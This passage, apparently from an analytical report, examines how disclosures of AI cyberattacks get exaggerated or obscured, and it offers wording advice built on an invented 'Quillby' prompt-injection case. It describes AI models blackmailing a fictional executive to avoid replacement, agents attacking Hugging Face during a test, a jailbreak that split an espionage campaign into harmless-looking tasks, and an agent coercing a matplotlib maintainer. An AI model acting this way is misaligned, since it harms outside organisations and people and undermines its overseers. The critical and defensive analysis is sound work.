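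The attack is much weaker evidence about criminals. Groups that attack with AI agents choose victims who have money or secrets, while these agents targeted Hugging Face to get information about their test. The main model was never public, and the agents ran without the usual protections. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have classified the activity as unsafe, but METR did not check that claim.

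The cases also don't show how often ordinary use leads to an attack, because both organisations had asked the models to hack, which most customers never do. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. The rates differ by a factor of more than 1,900, largely because Anthropic's figure counts successful break-ins and AISI's includes failed attempts by agents that had internet access by design.

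OpenAI's figures can't fill the gap. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most about 3.5 per cent of them. But the agents recruited and helped each other, so the 700 were not independent cases. Without the message board, far fewer might have joined.

The test at Epoch was closer to ordinary use, because the agent was not asked to hack anything and the safeguards were reportedly on. This weakens the argument that agents attack outsiders only when testers remove the safeguards. But the testers gave the agent an impossible task and ordered it never to stop, which few customers do.

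### A test result or a security incident?

A report that treats such an event as a test result explains which model the testers used, which safeguards were off, what the task was and how many runs there were. Without those details, readers could easily mistake AISI's one run in 12 for the risk of using a chatbot. But such a report can leave out the people outside the laboratory. OpenAI's statement that its own customers' data was safe, for example, doesn't help Hugging Face's customers.

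A report that treats the test as a security incident identifies the victims, the losses, the missed warnings and how long each victim took to find out. It also makes clear that the testing organisation has duties to the victims. But if the report omits the test conditions, readers may conclude that criminals already have the same model, or that any agent might do the same in ordinary use.

The title of OpenAI's (2026) first notice, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", mentions both the incident and the test. But the word "partner" hides that one company's agents had attacked the other. Epoch's report avoids this ambiguity by naming Epoch's own website as the target and a third party's evaluation as the setting.

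The choice also affects statistics. A database that records the Hugging Face attack only as a test will undercount the organisations that AI agents have harmed, while one that records it only as an intrusion will overcount attacks by criminals.

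## How do reports of AI attacks become misleading?

Some reports obscure an attack. OpenAI, for example, described its response to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a plan for the two companies to "partner". More often, reports make attacks sound more common or more successful than the evidence shows. Changing a few words in the original study, its summary or the news coverage is often enough to do this.

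### From "experiments or pranks" to "actively hijacking"

In April 2026, Google searched an archive of web pages for planted instructions and concluded that attackers were experimenting with indirect prompt injection, though their activity suggested "limited sophistication". Most of the injections seemed to come from website authors running "experiments or pranks". Google could tell from the search that the instructions existed, but not whether any AI agent had read or obeyed them.

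Several news sites described these results in stronger terms, which would have required evidence that Google did not have.

| Description | Source | Evidence needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Limited sophistication" | Google | The text of the injections, which Google had |
| An increase in "malicious attacks" | SecurityWeek | A count of deliberate attempts to harm someone |
| A web that is "filling up" with traps | Help Net Security | The number of traps at different times, compared with the size of the web |
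| Web pages "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents | AI News | Records of agents that obeyed the instructions |

SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* is the most faithful of the three retellings and includes Google's main qualification in its headline. But Google reported a 32 per cent rise in detections that it classed as malicious, and SecurityWeek called these detections "attempts" and "attacks". SecurityWeek also mentioned data going to an "attacker-specified" email address, without adding that Google considered the example of data theft it published to be an experiment by the site's author. CISA's test requires an intention to succeed, so such a page might not count as an attempted attack.

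Help Net Security exaggerated the scale. Google gave no total, and Khodayari's team had found injections of any kind on only about eight pages in a million. Even if the number of pages with injections had increased by 32 per cent, it would still have been fewer than 11 in a million.

AI News (2026) made the largest change. It presented a search for instructions as a report of successful attacks, and attributed that report to "Google researchers". It also wrote that an AI system reading a page with such instructions "executes the hidden instructions", as if this always happened. Khodayari's team tested models on injections found online, and the models followed them in 1.6 per cent of runs.

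AI News also left out the pranks and the low sophistication of the attacks. Its most detailed example is a recruiter's AI agent that reads a candidate's website and secretly emails out the company's staff directory. AI News asked readers to "picture" this, so it did not present the example as a real event. But the example does not come from Google's post, and readers had no real case to compare it with.

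Some of the alarm was easier to justify because Google itself described the threat as "maturing" and expected attacks to become larger and more sophisticated soon. A journalist could reasonably lead with that forecast, as long as readers could tell it apart from the findings. AI News's advice to limit what agents can do inside a company is also sensible, whether or not anyone has hijacked one.

### A real attack with little public evidence

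Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic kept most of the evidence private, so outsiders could not check reports of the campaign the way anyone can check the AI News headline against Google's post.

The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

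Anthropic said that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

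The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it was calculated. Anthropic cited the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. A share based on requests would make almost any automated tool look independent. A simple scanner can test thousands of entry points after one human command, and crediting it with 99.9 per cent of a break-in on that basis would overstate its role.

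A share based on time would give a different answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share was between 1 and 14 per cent. Neither method would count the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called that the hardest part and said people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The article's headline is sceptical, but it opens by stating that the hackers used Claude to "breach at least 30" organisations, which wrongly counts every organisation targeted as breached.

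### The case against Anthropic's report

Critics objected most strongly to the lack of indicators of compromise, without which other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also concluded that the hackers used language models, but it published its indicators and acknowledged that no single clue could prove AI use.

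Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. That may have helped those partners, but it did not let the public check the story. Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the critics implied, because an indicator such as a network address can help a victim discover an intrusion but cannot show whether a person or a model issued the commands.

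Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, asked for more relevant evidence: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had intervened. Anthropic could have published a selection with the victims' details removed, although some of the material might have taught other attackers how to get round Claude's safeguards.

Critics also complained that the group had used familiar tools. Anthropic agreed that the hackers had relied overwhelmingly on free software for security testing. That casts doubt on its description of the operation as "highly sophisticated", but not on the claim that AI was operating the tools.

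In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much work out of models that frustrated everyone else. The article also questioned the value of automation when so few of the attacks had succeeded. But automation can still be useful to an attacker when few attacks succeed. Suppose ten people working by hand would break into ten of 30 organisations, while one person with AI would break into five. The success rate falls by half, but break-ins per person rise from one to five. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, although Anthropic published nothing to support that figure.

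The research and advisory firm Forrester defended the disclosure in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It argued that dismissing such reports as hype creates blind spots, because only AI companies can see how attackers use their models. It acknowledged that the report was also marketing, but said Anthropic deserved some credit for its openness. Companies may well publish fewer disclosures if every one is ridiculed. That is a reason to welcome disclosures, but readers can do so without accepting every claim in them. Forrester treated the report as proof of how close autonomous attacks were, even though that was the point in dispute.

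### What later evidence did to each side

Events in 2026 supported Anthropic's general claim. The FBI has warned of attackers using a system of AI agents against organisations in several sectors, and Anthropic has described later campaigns in which AI carried out many stages of the attack. Tentler's doubt that criminals could get models to do such work is therefore much harder to defend than in 2025.

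The later cases involve other groups and often newer models, so they cannot confirm the 80 to 90 per cent figure for GTG-1002. They also support some of the scepticism about full autonomy, because nobody has publicly traced a theft to an exploit from a system like exploit_agent.

Most attackers still use known flaws, so the critics were also right that familiar methods remained important. But they were wrong to find this reassuring, because an AI system that only runs old tools can still do great damage if it runs them quickly against organisations that have not fixed old flaws.

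The request for checkable evidence has held up best. Outsiders could compare one part of Anthropic's September 2026 account of a Russian operation with an earlier Microsoft report, but no similar account from another investigator accompanied the GTG-1002 report.

### How 80 per cent of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Some misleading figures come from the research itself. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80 per cent of the ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

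The paper attributes 2,272 of the 2,811 incidents it examined, or 80.83 per cent, to criminal groups that used AI. Its table lists eight such groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so it seems to count every attack by these groups, whether or not anyone had found a sign of AI in it. By this method, if a gang used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all its attacks over two years would count as "AI-driven".

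The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also weak. The table cites only CISA advisories for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta, and Gooding (2025) points out that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mention AI. These four groups account for 1,707 attacks, and without them the share of "AI-driven" attacks falls from 81 to 20 per cent.

The reference for Akira, which accounts for 314 attacks, is a web page whose title is a prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the two years that the statistic covers. Judging by their titles, only the reference for FunkSec describes a group that was already using AI. FunkSec's 74 attacks are 2.6 per cent of the total, so very little of the 80 per cent was based on direct evidence. The 2.6 per cent is not a good estimate of AI's role in ransomware either, since criminals can use AI without leaving any sign of it.

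Siegel and colleagues also mixed laboratory demonstrations with real attacks. They named EyeSpy as an example of AI-driven attack automation, although the title of their source calls it a proof of concept. They described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware in 2017, as AI-powered. Both spread through conventional methods that don't require AI, such as exploiting flaws in Windows and using stolen passwords.

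Other writers repeated the 80 per cent figure with even less qualification. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the headline of an MIT Sloan blog post, quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, said that 80 per cent of attacks "now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". But the paper's own subtitle had already exaggerated by calling the attacks "AI-Driven".

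Beaumont, Marcus Hutchins and other security researchers criticized the paper in the autumn of 2025. Hutchins said he had burst out laughing at the title. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine adds that the school removed it from its website and announced a revised version.

Beaumont's own claim that AI-generated ransomware "is not a thing" was also too broad. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that investigators keep finding that intruders get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment. That is good evidence about how ransomware attacks begin, but much weaker evidence about whether the criminals used AI to write their software or messages. Several research teams believe that FunkSec did.

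### The executive who did not exist

In June 2025, Anthropic published the results of a test in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. Each model played an email assistant at an invented company. From the company's emails, it learned that the executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant that day. The model could send emails without human approval, and the researchers checked whether it would threaten to reveal the affair.

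Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, but results varied widely across the 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o blackmailed him in 15 runs, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B in nine, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, none of the models blackmailed him.

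Anthropic was open about how artificial the test was, saying at the start that the people and companies were fictional and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The researchers had deliberately closed off other options with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was available. They had also repeatedly rewritten the instructions to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

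Claude resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of the same prompt. If the researchers ran that prompt many more times, the rate would probably be between 90 and 98 per cent. The figure does not show how often Claude would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where the dilemma in the prompt would be rare and the model would usually have other options.

The headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, goes on to say that this happens when the models' "goals or existence is threatened". It includes the most striking number but does not mention that the threats were simulated. The article describes the fictional setting and quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, but someone who read only the headline would not know this.

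Nolan also wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79 per cent, but several models scored below 20 per cent. Anthropic made this mistake easier to make because its first chart shows only five of the 16 models, and DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest rate of those five. The chart with the full range comes much later, after the methods section.

An earlier headline gave even less context. When Anthropic first described the behaviour in May 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) left out of its headline that the engineer was fictional, although the first line below mentioned a "fictional test". A year later, The Jerusalem Post reported that the company was simulated and the executive fictional, but wrote that misconduct had occurred in as many as 96 per cent of "tested scenarios". The researchers had repeated one scenario 100 times. Misconduct in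 96 per cent of a hundred different scenarios would have been a far more general finding.

The artificial setting is not a good reason to dismiss the test either. In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it labelled the situation real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it labelled the situation a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed Kyle only because it recognised the scenario as fiction. It doesn't prove that the test understated the danger, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

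*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that has since occurred, in which an autonomous agent tried to coerce a maintainer of the software library matplotlib. He had rejected the agent's code, and it published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. The paper also reports that Anthropic's newer models do substantially better on the original blackmail tests. The 96 per cent figure is therefore out of date as a description of Claude, but the matplotlib case makes the general concern less hypothetical.

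### Where the exaggeration enters

Health research provides better evidence of where exaggeration starts than these individual cases do. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories about the research. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

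| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it when the release had it | Share of news stories with it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented more strongly as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A study of animals, cells or simulations applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

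Applying these rates to the number of stories in each group suggests that about 71 to 86 per cent of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type, followed a university press release that was already exaggerated. In most of the rest, journalists added the exaggeration themselves.

This was an observational study, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may both be tempted to overstate some research, and a scientist may make the same bold claim to each. The true rates of exaggeration could also be higher, because the journal articles used for comparison may have been exaggerated themselves.

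Exaggeration in press releases did not clearly attract more coverage. For claims about causes, 57 per cent of exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The plausible difference ranges from 9 percentage points lower to 22 higher. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats reduced coverage.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. It found the same link for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. The paper suggests that its definition of exaggerated advice was unreliable, because that definition would count a sensible warning added by a press officer as exaggeration. It again found no clear evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, although it cites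 a Dutch study in which such releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

The problem may also be correctable. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that press releases overstated causes less often after the original research, but the timing alone cannot show that the research caused the change.

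All this evidence applies to AI attacks only by analogy. Sumner and colleagues could compare each press release with a separate, peer-reviewed article. Anthropic published a full report on GTG-1002 alongside a summary for general readers, but that report was the company's own account and was not peer-reviewed. A security claim can also depend on confidential records that outsiders cannot examine.

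The exaggerations described in this section came from different sources. The one about ransomware was already in the paper, whereas AI News added the hijacked agents in its coverage of a fairly careful post by Google. ESET called a university prototype "the first AI-powered ransomware" in its own headline. These are well-known failures, so they can't show which source is most common.

### Who benefits

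Security companies earn more when customers fear a threat that their products address. Safe Security therefore had a reason to welcome a high figure for AI-driven ransomware, though this doesn't prove that the company wanted a false one. Security companies also have reasons to play down problems in their own products. Forrester complains that they reveal their own breaches only when they have to, and rarely discuss the attacks they face.

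AI laboratories have similarly mixed incentives, since a report of misuse advertises a model's power but also shows that its safeguards failed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released such models and those rules would have hurt it.

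Anthropic's past claims had given critics some reason to distrust the company. According to The Stack, Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, said in 2024 that a Claude model could find complex software vulnerabilities with very simple instructions. The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience, but those readers were the least able to notice the mistake.

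Academics compete for attention, publication and funding, and a surprising percentage in a title can help with all three. Researchers who depend on a company for access may also feel pressure to soften their criticism of it. For example, METR had to accept OpenAI's restrictions when it studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although there is no evidence that it softened its conclusions.

Journalists often have little time to read a long technical report, and they compete for readers who may see only the headline. An attack that has happened makes a better headline than one that might happen. Debunking is also popular, so a sceptical journalist can gain readers by treating a weakly supported claim as false.

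Even people inside the organisations at risk can gain from alarm. Forrester advises security managers to use disclosures like Anthropic's as "ammo" to seek larger budgets and protect jobs in their teams. The managers may well need the money, but they have little reason to point out that a demonstration took place in a laboratory when they are asking for it.

Exaggeration is often easier to expose than understatement. Critics could find the weaknesses in the ransomware paper by adding up its table and reading its references. When a company says that nobody exploited a flaw in its product, or that a test caused little damage, the records that could contradict the claim are usually on the company's own servers.

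## How should researchers and vendors describe such a result?

Readers are much less likely to misunderstand a demonstrated attack if the report states seven facts near the beginning:

1. What the researchers attacked, and in which version. If the report doesn't name the product, a flaw in one assistant can look like a flaw in all AI agents. If it doesn't give the version, customers can't tell whether they are affected.
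2. What the attacker had at the start, such as a password, inside knowledge or a place on the network. Otherwise readers may assume that any stranger could do the same. In AISI's cyber ranges, for example, the models started inside the network.
3. How often the attack worked, and out of how many attempts. "The attack works" could describe one lucky run, and "30 per cent" could mean three successes in ten or 300 in 1,000.
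4. Which safeguards were on. Otherwise readers may mistake a result from an unprotected model for a result from the public product.
5. Whether anyone has looked for the attack in the wild, and if so who looked, where and until when. If the report omits this, a worried reader may assume that criminals already use the attack, and a sceptic may assume that nobody does.
6. What the maker has fixed. Without this, some customers will waste time on a flaw that no longer exists, and others will trust a fix that is only partial.
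7. What the reader should do, even if the answer is "nothing". An alarming report with no advice leaves people to ignore it or to overreact.

### What counts as a success

Success rates are easy to misinterpret. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two ways to make one of Meta's Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. The older method had a success rate of 31 per cent and the newer one 89 per cent. But the older method was tested with one answer per request, while for the newer one software picked the most promising of 392 answers. An attack that works on only 1 per cent of independent attempts has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. The two rates therefore do not show that the newer method is better.

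Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 special techniques had achieved 88 per cent on the same model, although different software judged the answers.

Errors by the judging software can also distort a comparison between products. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all attempts against each of two products, and the software judges 80 per cent of attempts correctly on both. The measured success rates could still be 46 and 60 per cent. This would happen if the software counted 76 per cent of real successes and 16 per cent of failures as successes on the first product, and 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of failures on the second.

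Researchers and vendors who report a success rate should state what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how many attempts the attacker had at each target. Researchers who only want to show that an attack is possible need just one success and can leave out the rate.

### A press release rewritten

The companies, product and figures in this example are invented. A security company called Tarn issues this press release:

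> **AI agents can be hijacked to steal company data**
>
> Researchers at Tarn have discovered a critical flaw that lets hackers take over AI agents and silently steal confidential files. No business that uses AI is safe.

Tarn's laboratory notes contain the following facts.

| Fact | What Tarn knows |
|---|---|
| Target | Quillby 3.2, an email assistant that can also search a company's files |
| Attacker's starting point | The attacker can email an employee but has no password. The employee has to ask Quillby for a summary of the inbox |
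| Result | Tarn wrote 12 emails and tried each 20 times. Quillby sent a planted test file to Tarn's server in 36 of 240 attempts (15 per cent) |
| Safeguards | The maker's injection filter was on. Link approval, which asks the user before Quillby opens an outside link, was off, as it is by default. With it on, none of 60 attempts worked |
| Search for real attacks | The maker searched its records of the links Quillby opened between 1 August and 31 October and found no such attack. It has no records from customers who run Quillby on their own servers |
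| Fix | The maker released version 3.3 on 10 November. The same 12 emails still worked in 3 of 240 attempts |
| Advice | Install version 3.3 and turn on link approval |

The original headline is true in the sense that Tarn did hijack an AI agent, but it turns one product into a whole class. Nothing in the notes supports the last sentence. A better version would be:

> Researchers at Tarn made the AI assistant Quillby 3.2 send a planted file to their server by emailing instructions to a test account. The attack worked in 36 of 240 attempts under Quillby's default settings, which shows that an outsider can get company files out of Quillby 3.2 by email. Tarn did not test other assistants and does not know whether criminals use this attack. Quillby's maker found no such attacks between 1 August and 31 October on the servers it runs, but cannot check customers' own servers. The same emails worked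 in 3 of 240 attempts against version 3.3, a partial fix. Customers should install version 3.3 and turn on link approval.

The 15 per cent is an average over 12 emails. Suppose the best email worked in 11 of 20 attempts and seven never worked. A criminal would use the best one, so 15 per cent may understate the danger. But with only 20 attempts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for that email runs from 34 to 74 per cent. Tarn also chose it after seeing the results, so its true rate is probably somewhat lower than 55 per cent. The rate of 3 in 240 may also understate the danger, because an attacker could write new emails to get past version 3.3.

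Different readers need different details. Security staff need enough to find and stop the attack:

> When a user asks for an inbox summary, Quillby 3.2 can follow instructions in incoming email and put file contents in the address of an outside link. The attacker needs no password. The attack worked in 36 of 240 attempts (12 emails, 20 attempts each) with the injection filter on and link approval off. The maker found no such attacks in its link records for 1 August to 31 October, which do not cover self-hosted installations. The recommended steps are to install version 3.3, where the same emails worked in 3 of 240 attempts, turn on link approval, and search your records for unusually long links that Quillby opened after a summary.

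The general public needs fewer technical terms:

> Researchers have shown that a stranger could use an email to trick Quillby, an AI assistant that some companies use, into sending out company files. The trick worked in about 15 of every 100 attempts. Quillby's maker looked for real attacks up to the end of October and found none, but it could not check every customer. An update, version 3.3, makes the trick much less likely to work. If you use Quillby at work, you can ask your IT department whether it has installed the update.

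Policymakers need to know how far the result extends and what they could change:

> An outsider can get company files out of Quillby 3.2, an AI email assistant, by sending an email. This worked in 36 of 240 attempts under the default settings. The maker found no real attacks up to 31 October on the servers it runs, but nobody has checked servers run by anyone else. The test covered one product and does not show how common such attacks are. Public bodies that use Quillby should install version 3.3, a partial fix, and turn on link approval. Rules for government purchasing could require suppliers to turn such protections on by default.

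All three versions report the same success rate, limits of the search and partial fix, and differ only in technical detail and advice. If the public version said that hackers "are" tricking Quillby, it would be claiming that real attacks are happening, and Tarn has no evidence of that.

### "No evidence of exploitation"

A company can report "no evidence" after a thorough investigation or after none at all. As Rapid7 (2015) pointed out in a blog post, the company may still be working through plenty of records, or may never have collected any that investigators could use. Microsoft's assurance that nobody had exploited EchoLeak had this weakness, because the company did not publicly explain how it had searched.

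| Wording | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "We have not looked for attacks" | Nobody has searched |
| "We searched these records for this pattern between these dates and found no attacks" | Somebody has searched, and readers can see what the search could have missed |
| "Our records show that no attack took place" | The records cover every route the attacker could have used, for as long as the flaw existed |

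Rapid7 would rather read a statement like the one in the last row, which is the most reassuring, but few companies have records complete enough to justify it. The second statement is usually the best a company can honestly offer. If Quillby 3.2 came out in May, for example, the maker's search missed the first three months, and a search for long links would miss an attacker who used another route.

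Sometimes a company finds suspicious activity and has to decide who was behind it. After a flaw in products from ServiceNow, a business software company, became public, the company said researchers had reported it through reward programmes. An outside expert told SC Media that researchers had clearly been active, but at least one system linked to the activity had also targeted other companies' services. He advised against calling all of it harmless research until the investigation was complete. In such cases, "we found activity that we believe came from researchers, and are still investigating" is more accurate than "no evidence of exploitation".

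### "First"

Whether a claim to be first is true depends on the category. ESET could call PromptLock the first AI-powered ransomware, but not the first malware to use a language model, because LAMEHUG was already public. A writer can also make almost anything a first by narrowing the category, as in "the first attack on Quillby 3.2 by email".

Before claiming that a result is the first of its kind, the writer also has to search for earlier cases, and even a good search finds only published ones. Psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn worded such a claim well in a study of weather warnings. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they described their result as "the first evidence of which we are aware" from a controlled experiment that a particular effect occurs in weather-related decisions. Readers can tell from this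 wording what kind of earlier study would disprove the claim.

Tarn could write: "We know of no earlier public report of an email attack that made Quillby leak files. We searched the maker's security notices and two vulnerability databases on 1 November." If somebody then finds an older case, Tarn can correct the claim without embarrassment. Calling the attack "the first" often adds nothing, since customers have to install the same update either way.

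### Likelihood and confidence

"Could" and "may" mean that an attack is possible but don't indicate how probable it is. US intelligence agencies express probability with standard terms from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. ICD 203 contains two sets of these terms, and analysts are asked not to mix them.

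| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Readers who haven't seen this table will interpret its probability words differently, so a public report should print the percentage beside the word. An analyst's forecasts are well calibrated only if events the analyst calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A company can check this by keeping its old forecasts and counting how often the events in them happened at each stated percentage.

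Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence describes how good the grounds are for estimating that chance. A person who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. Someone handed a bent coin might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their estimate.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse them. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" could leave a reader thinking that the chance is moderate. Tarn could instead write: "An attempt on a Quillby customer within six months is likely (55–80 per cent). Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we base it on attacks against other AI tools." Google's "high confidence" that AI helped criminals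 find a zero-day flaw is harder to interpret, because Google gave no probability.

Intelligence agencies learned the importance of explaining their confidence from the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate stated how confident analysts were without explaining why. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

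The directive also requires analysts to separate what they know from what they assume or conclude. Tarn knows that 36 attempts worked, but its belief that criminals will try the attack is a judgement, and readers should be able to tell the two apart.

### Does careful wording cost coverage?

Press officers may fear that journalists will ignore a careful headline. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases on health research from nine British press offices. The offices sent in their drafts shortly before publication, and the researchers assigned each draft at random to one of four groups:

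- For 64 drafts, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence. If a study had only found a correlation, for example, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk".
- For 79, they suggested a sentence about whether the study could establish a cause.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For the remaining 89, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

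The offices were free to refuse. Adams and colleagues then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases. News outlets covered 55 per cent of the releases in the groups chosen for matched claims, the same share as in the other groups. They covered 53 per cent of the releases for which the added sentence was suggested and 56 per cent of those for which it was not, a difference that chance could explain.

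This result is weaker than it looks, because the groups ended up with similar press releases. Many drafts were already careful, and the offices rejected some of the suggestions. In releases about observational studies, 76 per cent of final headlines were suitably cautious where the team had planned to match claims to evidence, compared with 70 per cent in the other releases. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss of coverage from matching claims to evidence, because its margin of error includes a fall from 55 to about 46 per cent.

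The researchers also compared the releases by what they actually contained. News headlines matched the evidence in 60 per cent of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32 per cent when it did not. Releases with an explicit statement about causes got coverage more often than the others (66 against 52 per cent). But this comparison was not randomised, and the offices may have written more carefully about studies that were more newsworthy anyway.

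The trial therefore gives no sign that careful wording reduces coverage, though it can't rule out that it does. It also suggests that the caution belongs in the headline. When a release contained a statement about causes, 20 per cent of the news stories included one, compared with less than 1 per cent when it did not. Since four in five stories left the statement out even when the release had one, a headline has to be accurate without it. Readers are more likely to see "36 of 240 attempts" in Tarn's headline than a warning in the sixth paragraph.

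### Do caveats make people complacent?

Some security staff worry that readers will stop caring about an attack once they learn it happened in a laboratory. Research on uncertainty suggests that the form of the caveat affects how readers react. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing a number, such as British unemployment. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and some also read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance.

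*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures. It found that giving a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 8 and 20 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, but 25 to 49 per cent took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

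Experiments on decisions are more relevant than experiments on trust, because trusting advice is different from acting on it. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to use a forecast to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. When the forecast included a probability, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

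Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. On average, paying is the better choice when

probability of loss × size of loss > cost of prevention

Firm advice was better at keeping players to the choice that was usually right, but probabilities were better at persuading them to depart from it when the forecast called for that. Most security warnings ask people to make this kind of departure. Giving players both had most of the benefits of each.

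The same formula shows that acting on a result can be worthwhile even when the result comes with caveats. If an update costs a company $2,000 in staff time and would prevent a $100,000 loss, it is worth installing whenever the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. Even a loss rated "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale can therefore justify the work.

### Do repeated alarms make people stop listening?

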